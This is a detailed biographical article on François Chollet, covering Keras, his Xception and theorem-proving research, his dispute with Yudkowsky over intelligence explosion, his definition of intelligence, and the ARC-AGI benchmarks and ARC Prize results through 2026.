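# François Chollet: from ENSTA Paris and Keras at Google to ARC Prize and Ndea

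## Education in France, the creation of Keras and the move to Google

François Chollet (born 1989) is a French software engineer and artificial intelligence researcher. He wrote Keras, a free software library that about two million developers use to build AI models, and designed the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a machine solves problems that are new to it. He worked at Google from 2015 to 2024 and then co-founded a research lab, Ndea. He did much to spread deep learning but is also one of its best-known sceptics. In 2024 TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The accompanying profile, *Francois Chollet*, centres on his argument that more data and computing power will not by themselves produce general intelligence.

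A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting their weights on examples. Large language models (LLMs), the basis of systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks trained to predict text. Chollet's ARC Prize foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

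### Before Google

Little is documented about Chollet's early years, and most of it comes from Chollet himself. He graduated in 2012 from ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, with a *diplôme d'ingénieur*, roughly a master's degree in engineering. His personal site lists his software, books, papers and essays, but not his degrees.

Chollet described his route into AI in an interview with TOPBOTS, an AI trade publication, while he was working at Google. At 15 or 16 he started listening to recorded MIT lectures on neuropsychology to learn how the mind works, but concluded that neuropsychology could not explain it. He first encountered AI through its symbolic branch, which relies on explicit rules and search. That disappointed him too, because he found the algorithms useful but unrelated to cognition. He ended up in cognitive developmental robotics, where researchers build robots to test hypotheses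 about how young children's minds develop.

Chollet co-wrote at least one practical robotics paper in this period. *Tracing Commodities in Indoor Environments for Service Robotics* (2012), written with O. M. Mozos and five others, describes a room that helps a robot fetch things for elderly people. Sensors in the floor and in several "intelligent cabinets" feed a central system, which passes the information to the robot. According to MDWiki's 2024 encyclopedia article *François Chollet*, he also did research at the University of Tokyo in 2012 and entered that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition, which Geoffrey Hinton and two students won with a deep neural network. The article's only source for this is a 2019 interview, and Chollet's site does not mention Tokyo, so the account is best treated as unconfirmed.

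The dates given for his start in deep learning also vary. He told TOPBOTS that he began learning about it in 2009 and built layered models in 2010, but in *about the authors*, the biographical note to his latest textbook, Chollet and Watson put the start of his work in 2012. Both accounts can be right, because the 2010 models were stacks of matrix factorisations (a way of breaking a large table of numbers into smaller ones) and contained no neural networks.

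Chollet moved from robotics, which he said "doesn't really pay the bills", to applied work in the advertising industry, on fraud protection and recommendation engines. He also built two products, which he lists on his site. Wysp, which he ran from 2011 to 2014, was a social network for people learning to draw that peaked at about 25,000 monthly users. QuickAnswers.io (2014–2015) was a question-answering service. It rewrote the user's question in a standard form, ran a Google search, pulled relevant snippets from the top results and gave them to a small language model, which composed a reply. This method is now called retrieval-augmented generation, and many chatbots use it.

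### Why he wrote Keras

The language model in QuickAnswers was an LSTM (long short-term memory), and Keras grew out of work on LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries a memory forward, using learned "gates" to control what it keeps and drops. LSTMs were a niche interest in early 2015, when most people in deep learning worked on images with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect patterns wherever they occur.

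In PyImageSearch's *An interview with François Chollet* (2018), Chollet described the deep learning tools available before he created Keras. Caffe, the popular choice for computer vision, handled convolutional networks and little else. Torch 7 was more capable, but its users had to program in Lua, which lacked Python's many tools for handling data, so anyone with an unusual file format had to write the code to read it. Chollet admired Theano, a Python library, but it was very low-level, and users had to write nearly everything from scratch. As far as he knew, nobody had published a reusable LSTM; the existing ones were research code. He was working on question-answering at the time and decided to write his own library on top of Theano.

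He began work on Keras in February 2015 and released it in late March. By his account, it was the first Python library to support both recurrent and convolutional networks. In a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's AI Podcast, he said that having users define networks in ordinary Python code was another decision that went against the mainstream. Caffe and several other libraries used static configuration files at the time. Keras users could instead build a model with the same loops and functions they would use in any other program.

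Chollet chose the name *Keras*, Greek for "horn", only on the day of the release. According to *About Keras 3*, a page of the library's documentation, it alludes to a passage in the *Odyssey* in which false dreams reach sleepers through a gate of ivory and true ones through a gate of horn. The dream spirits are the *Oneiroi*, and the same page traces the library to a research project called ONEIROS (Open-ended Neuro-Electronic Intelligent Robot Operating System). That would tie Keras to his earlier robotics work. But in both interviews he gave the lack of good tools for recurrent networks as his reason for creating Keras and did not mention the robot project, so ONEIROS probably explains the name better than the design.

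### How Keras works

Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as 784 numbers, and the answer is one of ten digits. Apart from loading the images, the whole program in present-day Keras looks like this:

```python
import keras
from keras import layers

model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input(shape=(784,)),
    layers.Dense(64, activation="relu"),
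    layers.Dense(10, activation="softmax"),
])
model.compile(loss="sparse_categorical_crossentropy", optimizer="sgd")
model.fit(images, labels, batch_size=32, epochs=5)
guesses = model.predict(new_images)
```

The first statement defines the layers. In a `Dense` layer, every unit receives every input. Each of the 64 units in the first layer multiplies the 784 pixel values by 784 weights and adds up the products and a constant. `relu` then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The ten units of the second layer compute sums from those 64 results in the same way, but `softmax` converts the ten sums into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as the probabilities of the ten digits. The network has 784 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 10 + 10 = 50,890 adjustable numbers. Keras works out the size of each table of weights and fills it with starting values, so the user never has to write these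 numbers down.

`compile` fixes what counts as an error and how to reduce it. The loss chosen here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. If that probability was 90%, the loss is about 0.11; if it was 10%, the loss is 2.3. The optimizer, `sgd` (stochastic gradient descent), nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)

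`fit` trains the network. Keras runs 32 images through it, averages the loss, computes the derivatives for all 50,890 numbers by working backwards from the last layer to the first, and applies the update. It then repeats this with the next 32. Five passes through the 60,000 training images take 9,375 updates. `predict` runs new images through the trained network and returns ten probabilities for each.

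Theano computed derivatives automatically, but in 2015 its users still had to create the tables of weights, write the formula for each layer, specify the update rule and program the loop over batches. Chollet liked the `fit` function in scikit-learn, a Python library for older kinds of machine learning, and took from it the idea of collapsing all this into one call.

### Keras inside Google

Chollet joined Google about six months after releasing Keras. He told Fridman that the move was unrelated to Keras and that he joined a research team working on image classification, where he later designed the Xception network. There he saw an internal version of TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning library, and thought of it as an improved Theano. Google published TensorFlow in November 2015, and in December he adapted Keras to it. He moved everything that depended on the underlying library into one module,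 the "backend", so that the same Keras code could run on either Theano or TensorFlow. Theano stayed the default for another year because it was faster and had fewer bugs.

Keras was still a side project, but it had more than 50,000 users by the time of a 2016 interview, freeCodeCamp's *Building online communities*. In the interview, Chollet already called deep learning both revolutionary and "somewhat overhyped". Around October 2016, Rajat Monga, who led TensorFlow, invited him to spend a quarter with the TensorFlow team, and he never went back to his old team.

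In *Big deep learning news* (2017), Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, reported that Keras would be the first high-level library added to TensorFlow's core. She was delighted, and wrote that plain TensorFlow "makes me feel like I'm not smart enough" to use it. The following year Google made Keras the standard interface of TensorFlow 2.0. TensorFlow's *Standardizing on Keras* (2018) explained that having a single interface would reduce confusion and help newcomers get started.

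Chollet later distanced himself from that choice. When he left Google in November 2024, he answered questions in xnx's thread *Francois Chollet is leaving Google* on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He wrote that TensorFlow's leaders, three grades above him at Google, had made the decision in 2018. Their team had more than 50 people, while Keras was "just me and the open-source community". He thought in retrospect that Keras would have done better as an independent library running on several backends, but that keeping it independent would have meant quitting Google.

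The merger tied Keras to TensorFlow. From version 2.4 Keras ran on no other library, and each release of the built-in Keras worked only with the matching release of TensorFlow. Meanwhile, many researchers were moving to PyTorch, a rival library from Facebook, and Google had developed another library, JAX.

Keras 3, a full rewrite released in November 2023 after five months of public testing, reversed course by running on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. According to *Introducing Keras 3.0*, a user can train a model on one of them, save it and reload it on another, provided that any custom parts use only Keras's own operations. Users can switch to whichever runs their model fastest, which in the developers' benchmarks was usually but not always JAX. More people can also use each model, since the developers estimated that only about half the community could use one written purely in TensorFlow or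 PyTorch. Results match across the three to within about one part in ten million per operation, though small differences can build up over a long training run.

Development has continued since Chollet left, and version 3.15.1 was released on 29 July 2026. The Keras home page lists CERN, NASA, the US National Institutes of Health and Waymo's self-driving cars among the users. The total number of users is less certain. Chollet put it at 250,000 in 2018, and the Keras 3 announcement put it at 2.5 million. Jia and Amatriain (2024), writing for Google in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!*, gave "over two million". Use has grown, but these are round numbers from people with a stake in the project.

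### Too easy to start, too hard to change

The standard complaint about Keras is that it is easy at first but hard to use for more unusual work. One commenter in the same Hacker News thread had loved it at the start of a PhD in 2017 but called it "the wrong abstraction" because it became too difficult when they needed something non-standard, such as a custom loss function. They found raw TensorFlow even worse, taking a week to get a simple loop working. PyTorch worked immediately, and they doubted they would have finished the PhD in time without it.

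Chollet replied that the Keras of 2016 and 2017 was much less flexible than Keras 3. Keras now follows the principle of "progressive disclosure of complexity". A user can start with `fit` and then replace one part of it, such as the loss computation or the whole training step, while Keras handles the rest. A user who wants full control can write the entire training loop.

This is a good answer about Keras today, but it does not rebut the commenter's experience. Chollet had conceded the point to Fridman in 2019, when he said that the old framework "was getting in the way" for users who needed a lot of flexibility. He did not concede the broader charge that a one-line `fit` hides too much, and said that hiding the details was exactly the point. That seems right for a data scientist with a standard problem, but a researcher who studies the training procedure needs to see inside it. By the time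 Keras made that comfortable, many such researchers had already settled on PyTorch.

### The textbooks

Chollet told PyImageSearch that people had used Keras to run a salmon farm and to allocate micro-loans in developing countries, problems that he thought Silicon Valley was barely aware of. He believed the people who understood such problems should be able to build the solutions themselves, so the tools had to be free and easy to learn.

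His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* follows from the same idea. He wrote it for programmers and explained the mathematical concepts in code, because he considered mathematical notation an unnecessary barrier. Manning published the first edition in November 2017 and a version for the statistical language R, adapted by J. J. Allaire, two months later. The Python book has sold more than 100,000 copies and exists in a dozen translations. A second edition followed in October 2021. Chollet worked with Matthew Watson, a core maintainer of Keras at Google, on the third edition, published in September 2025. By then the book had grown from 384 pages to 648, with new chapters on image generation and building a small GPT-like language model.

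## Research at Google: image recognition, formal reasoning and a definition of intelligence

Chollet's best-known result from his first years at Google is Xception, an image-recognition network. In the same period he worked on machine learning for mathematical proofs, and in 2019 he published the definition of intelligence behind the ARC-AGI tests.

### Xception

In *Xception* (2016), Chollet described a convolutional network that replaces nearly all its ordinary convolutions with depthwise separable convolutions, which require less computation.

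Inside such a network, an image is a stack of grids called channels. At the input, three channels hold the red, green and blue values of each pixel. In later layers, each channel records where some learned pattern occurs. An ordinary 3×3 convolution computes each value in an output channel from a 3×3 patch of every input channel. If the layer turns 128 channels into 256, each output channel needs 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, so the whole layer needs 256 × 1,152 = 294,912.

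A depthwise separable convolution does this in two steps. The first slides one 3×3 filter over each input channel separately, which takes 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights. The second computes each of the 256 output channels, pixel by pixel, as a weighted sum of the 128 filtered channels, which takes 128 × 256 = 32,768 weights. The total is 33,920 weights, less than an eighth of the ordinary layer's.

The drawback is that the layer can no longer learn a different spatial pattern for every pair of input and output channels. Chollet assumed that it rarely needs to. Google's earlier Inception networks relied on a weaker version of this assumption by dividing the channels into three or four groups, and Xception ("extreme Inception") gives every channel its own group. Laurent Sifre had developed the operation as an intern at Google Brain in 2013. Chollet's contribution was to recognise Inception as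 a halfway point between the two kinds of convolution and to build a large network based entirely on Sifre's operation.

He tested it against Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, and on JFT, an internal Google dataset of 350 million images in 17,000 classes.

| | Inception V3 | Xception |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (ImageNet version) | 23,626,728 | 22,855,952 |
| ImageNet: first guess correct | 78.2% | 79.0% |
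| ImageNet: correct label in first five guesses | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| JFT: precision score, plain network | 6.36 | 6.70 |
| JFT: precision score, with two extra layers | 6.50 | 6.78 |
| Training steps per second | 31 | 28 |

Xception's gain over Inception V3 is marginal on ImageNet but reaches a relative 4.3% on JFT for the larger versions of the networks. Chollet suspected that the gains differed because Inception V3's designers had fitted it too closely to ImageNet. Since the two networks are almost the same size, he attributed the improvement to better use of the weights. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Xception, because he kept most of the training settings that suited Inception V3. He also stopped the JFT runs after a month, when full training would have taken more than three, so the final gap could have been different.

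### Machine learning for mathematical proofs

Christian Szegedy, who had introduced Inception, also wrote two papers with Chollet on theorem proving. An automated theorem prover is a program that uses the rules of logic to combine known statements until it reaches the one to be proved. The number of possible combinations becomes enormous when the library of known statements is large, so it helps to select the relevant statements first. In *DeepMath*, Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to select them. As far as they knew, nobody had applied deep learning to theorem proving on a large scale before.

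They used Mizar, a library of 57,917 theorems in a form that computers can check. One network turned the theorem to be proved into a list of numbers, a second did the same for a statement from the library, and a third used both lists to estimate how likely the statement was to help. The prover then received the 16 highest-ranked statements and, if it failed, received more, up to 1,024.

The test set held about 2,700 theorems, all known to be provable by an automatic prover given the right statements. The best combination of networks led to proofs of 67.9% of them, compared with 65.1% for an older method with hand-designed features. The networks and the older method tended to succeed on different theorems, and all the methods together proved 80.9%. Two of the networks also led to proofs of 823 Mizar statements that no automatic method had proved before.

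In *HolStep*, Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017) published a dataset of about 2.2 million steps from 11,400 proofs. Half the steps had been useful in the final proof, and the task was to identify them. Their best networks were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but a much simpler model that considered only which symbols occurred in a step reached 71%. The networks did no better when they were also given the theorem being proved, even though a step's usefulness depends on the goal. The researchers concluded that the networks were matching patterns of symbols and not doing any logical reasoning.

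Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems have since proved major open theorems. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) lists them as the seminal works on choosing premises with neural networks. Chollet would soon argue that AI systems in general can score well on a task without having the ability a person would need for it, and HolStep is an early example.

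### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In 2017 Chollet published an essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. It argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, responded to it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply quotes the essay under an earlier title, which had "impossibility" instead of "implausibility".

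Chollet's first argument was that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over the world, which suggested to him that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. He held that most human problem-solving takes place in civilisation as a whole, through books, computers and institutions, so a better brain alone would change little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a factory whose other machines stay the same.

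His second argument was that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces technology, which produces better instruments for science. Yet each improvement exposes a new bottleneck, and researchers need ever longer training to reach the edge of their field. He returned to this on the AI Podcast in 2019, saying that science consumes exponentially growing resources but makes roughly linear progress. As evidence, he cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries from the past century or so and found no upward trend.

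Yudkowsky argued only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one would happen. Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that nearly all of those problems are noise, whereas the real world has patterns, and some methods pick up far more of them than others. He gave the example of Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads in a row the chance of tails is 1/6. Laplace's rule works for a coin of any bias, which makes it more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still, and can also notice when heads and tails alternate.

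He pointed out that all human brains are nearly identical in design, so comparing people with high IQs to others reveals little about what a different design could do. He added that any argument of this kind would also have to explain why humans can walk on the Moon and chimpanzees cannot. He emphasized AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He agreed that scientific progress had recently been roughly linear, but he blamed human bureaucracy and noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its own bottlenecks. If researchers could think a thousand times faster, he expected bottlenecks to absorb much of the gain but AI to still advance perhaps 50 times faster.

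Yudkowsky had the better argument about the theorem, and Chollet grants in his 2019 paper on intelligence that it concerns a distribution of problems unlike the one in our universe. In the same paper, he sees no reason in principle why human learning efficiency should be an upper limit. His bottleneck argument has held up better. Economic growth disproves the claim that no self-improving system can grow exponentially, but an economy that takes decades to double is growing too slowly to count as an explosion. The remaining factual question is how much AI can speed up AI research before something else limits it.

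In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing each used on experiments to reach a given score. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as efficient. By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months from 2023 until then. Computing power for experiments is the sort of bottleneck Chollet had in mind, and models that need less of it ease that bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the result does not cover the choice of what to work on.

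### Why skill does not show intelligence

The 2017 essay relied on a view of intelligence that Chollet did not define until *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). This long paper begins with a criticism of how researchers measured progress. They usually picked a task, such as chess or a video game, and built a system to beat people at it.

For people, skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it with general abilities that are also useful for other things. A machine can play well without those abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through moves, although many researchers in the 1970s had thought that a champion-level program would need planning, reasoning and learning. Its makers had learned little about anything except board games.

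Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill in two ways. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, in which case the skill reflects their intelligence, or they can supply enormous amounts of practice. He imagined a program that only stores situations with good responses to them, and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game but would understand nothing outside that game.

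Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found within days how to beat it reliably. The system handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### The definition and the formula

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. If two people start with the same knowledge and practise a new game for an hour, the more intelligent one is whoever ends up playing better. In simplified form, his formula is:

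intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

*Value* is how much the task matters to whoever is doing the measuring. *Skill* is the level of performance that counts as solving it. Chollet defined the other three terms by the length of computer programs. Take the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- *Priors* are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
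- *Experience* is the share that the system's training supplies. It includes only information that is relevant to the task and still new to the system when it arrives, so repetition costs a fast learner nothing.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that someone would still have to write if they already had the starting system and the shortest program that was perfect in training.

The last term, generalisation difficulty, is high when the shortest program that fits the past examples does poorly on new ones. Suppose a system must label points on a line and has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both examples but fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

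For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 0.8. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so on this task the first is twice as intelligent. A program that could already do the task before training would score close to zero however well it performed, because it had nothing left to generalise. The full formula also averages over the different courses training might take, which lowers the score of a system that learns the task only some of the time.

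No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so these quantities can only be approximated. Chollet did not calculate a score for any person or machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet had made a similar point, writing that he was not offering the "one true" definition, only one that researchers could act on.

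To compare a machine with a person, one also has to know what the person starts with. Chollet took his answer from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, according to which people are born with four kinds of assumption about the world:

- Objects hold together, go on existing when out of sight, and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
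- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A fair test should require only these. That rules out language and even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means.

### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The paper ends with such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private so developers could not prepare for them. He avoided generating the tasks with a single program, because anyone who worked out how it operated could solve them all.

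Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets a new input and must produce the whole output grid, including its size. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has three attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

In one of the tasks in the paper, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A one-row version might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for black:

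```
example 1:   R . . . . B       →   . . . . R B
example 2:   B . . R . .       →   B R . . . .
test:        . . B . . . . R   →   ?
```

The first example fits the rule "red moves four cells to the right", but the second does not. Both fit the rule "red moves to the second-to-last cell on blue's side", which in the test would carry red through blue to the second cell. The examples alone therefore don't determine the answer. Most people never consider this second rule, because core knowledge leads them to see two objects and expect the moving one to stop when it hits the other. They put red in the fourth cell, next to blue.

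Chollet reported that each task had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, and that as far as he knew, no machine-learning method, including deep learning, could make meaningful progress on them. Three people are a very small sample, and he said he hoped to collect proper data on human performance later.

A common objection is that ARC measures only skill at one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that other definitions of AGI are so loose that existing systems meet them, while Chollet's may be too narrow to say much about general intelligence. Chollet had already argued in 2019 that ARC resembles IQ tests, which predict how well people do at all sorts of mental work. By his own reasoning about chess, that is not enough, because a link between two abilities in people need not hold in a machine that acquired one of them differently.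 He admitted that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything else, and called his hopes for the test "highly speculative".

The test also departs from the definition, which concerns efficiency, because an ARC score is simply the share of tasks solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar scores can differ more than a thousandfold in cost. Now that AI models solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to apply it to closely related problems. Chollet had himself suggested a better format, in which the solver could ask for new examples until it reliably got them right, and its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed.

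He also worried that the 1,000 tasks might overlap enough for someone to solve them by a shortcut, and planned public contests to find out. The first ran in 2020 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the hidden tasks without deep learning. Wind wrote a large set of basic grid operations by hand, such as cropping, reflecting and recolouring. For each task, his program tried vast numbers of combinations of these operations and kept those that reproduced the examples. It therefore relied on large-scale search and much of Wind's own knowledge, which is close to what Chollet meant by buying skill.

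## ARC Prize with Mike Knoop: the competitions and results from 2024 to 2026

Two more ARC contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By early 2024 the best programs still solved only about a third of the hidden tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the test's second version, developers had scaled up LLMs more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

Mike Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software connects other companies' apps. He had been working on AI there and found that few of the researchers he met had heard of ARC. He and Chollet launched ARC Prize on 11 June 2024. ARC Prize (2024) called the competition a million-dollar experiment to test whether AGI needs new ideas.

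The largest award was a grand prize for solving 85% of the private tasks. Entries run on Kaggle without an internet connection, so teams cannot use commercial models such as GPT or Claude, and the private tasks cannot leak. Winners have to publish their code, and ARC Prize now requires this before a team receives its official score. Teams also have little computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize scores commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set because their makers' servers receive the tasks during testing.

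In the first year, 1,430 teams took part and raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI reached 55.5% but did not publish its solution, so it could not win a prize. The ARChitects won with 53.5%, but no team claimed the grand prize.

Much of the gain came from test-time adaptation, which means training a neural network further on each new puzzle before it answers. The ARChitects' program took the few solved examples in each puzzle, made many variants by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids, and briefly trained the network on them. It then compared several candidate answers and chose the one to which the network still assigned a high probability when the puzzle was rotated or recoloured. On a second leaderboard, entrants could use commercial LLMs and 1,000 times as much computing, but their scores rose at about the same pace.

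### OpenAI's o3

Two weeks after ARC Prize published these results, OpenAI passed 85% with a system that the rules excluded. The system, o3, was a reasoning model, an LLM trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version had solved 75.7% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a task, compared with the roughly $5 a task it had paid people, and later raised its estimate for the run tenfold.

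Chollet wrote the accompanying report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning while it worked on a task, in effect looking for a program written in ordinary language. That would make it a different kind of system from a plain LLM, but OpenAI had not published how it worked.

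The preview also differed from the model that OpenAI later released. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and given it more computing power than the released o3 could use. The released model reached 53% at its medium setting. Chollet had published the training tasks for developers to use, so OpenAI was allowed to train on them, but doing so makes the preview's score weaker evidence of what o3 could do with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

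### The foundation and ARC-AGI-2

In January 2025 Chollet and Knoop turned ARC Prize into a nonprofit foundation, with Greg Kamradt as president. It released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March.

The first version had two known weaknesses. Brute-force search could solve too many of its tasks. Together, the entries in the 2020 contest had solved 49% of the private set, although no single entry came close to that. There was also little evidence that people could solve the tasks, because only two people had tried the private set, scoring 97% and 98%.

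ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids, but its rules are harder to find by trying combinations of simple operations. A puzzle may combine several rules that affect each other, or apply a rule differently depending on a feature of the grid. The foundation also tested the tasks on members of the public, with between two and ten people attempting each one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task included in the test was solved by at least two people. People can therefore solve all of ARC-AGI-2 between them, but a typical person would not get every task right.

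The new version was much harder for AI. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a lot of computing power. The released o3 scored no more than 3% at its low and medium settings.

The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chipmaker NVIDIA won with 24.03%, far below the 85% needed for the $700,000 grand prize. Their model had about four billion weights, and NVIDIA said it beat far larger and more expensive ones. It relied on artificially generated puzzles and test-time training, and cost about 20 cents a task.

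Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task. The startup Poetiq reached 54% for about $30 a task by building a "refinement loop" around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In this loop, a program proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks it against the puzzle's examples and uses the errors to revise it. The same idea worked in very small networks. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 paper prize with a network of seven million weights that repeatedly corrects its own answer. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

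ARC Prize also found a reason to distrust the rising scores. Its software gives models the grids as digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. The private tasks were new to it, but they were similar enough to the public ones for that familiarity to help. ARC Prize could not tell how much it helped or whether developers had intended it.

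### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games played on a grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player must work out what each action does, which objects are dangerous and how to complete the level. Later levels are harder and build on what the player learned earlier. Like the puzzles, the games require only core knowledge.

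This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the earlier measure, the share of puzzles solved, because it accounts for how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 40 actions, an AI that finishes in 40 matches it, and one that takes 200 gets a lower score. Computation between moves does not count as an action, however much the AI uses.

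When ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3, it reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% for Anthropic's new model.

### The dispute over the harness

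An LLM retains nothing from one request to the next, so for every move, a program called a harness has to send it the current state of the game and any information it needs about earlier moves.

On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score largely to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

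OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the "100%" in ARC Prize's announcement means that people can solve every game, not that a typical player gets full marks.

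Claude Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the semi-private games, which seem to be harder than the public ones. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's result on the public games therefore did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, despite The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

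ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. If every company supplies its own software, a higher score may reflect better software rather than a better model. The risk is greatest when developers build a harness with the test in mind. One harness, designed around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

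The Decoder reported that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 or containing information about its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Both of OpenAI's settings met that condition, so Chollet largely conceded the company's point.

ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. One uses the "standard harness" defined in its testing policy, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses a "provider adapter", which relies on the company's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories.

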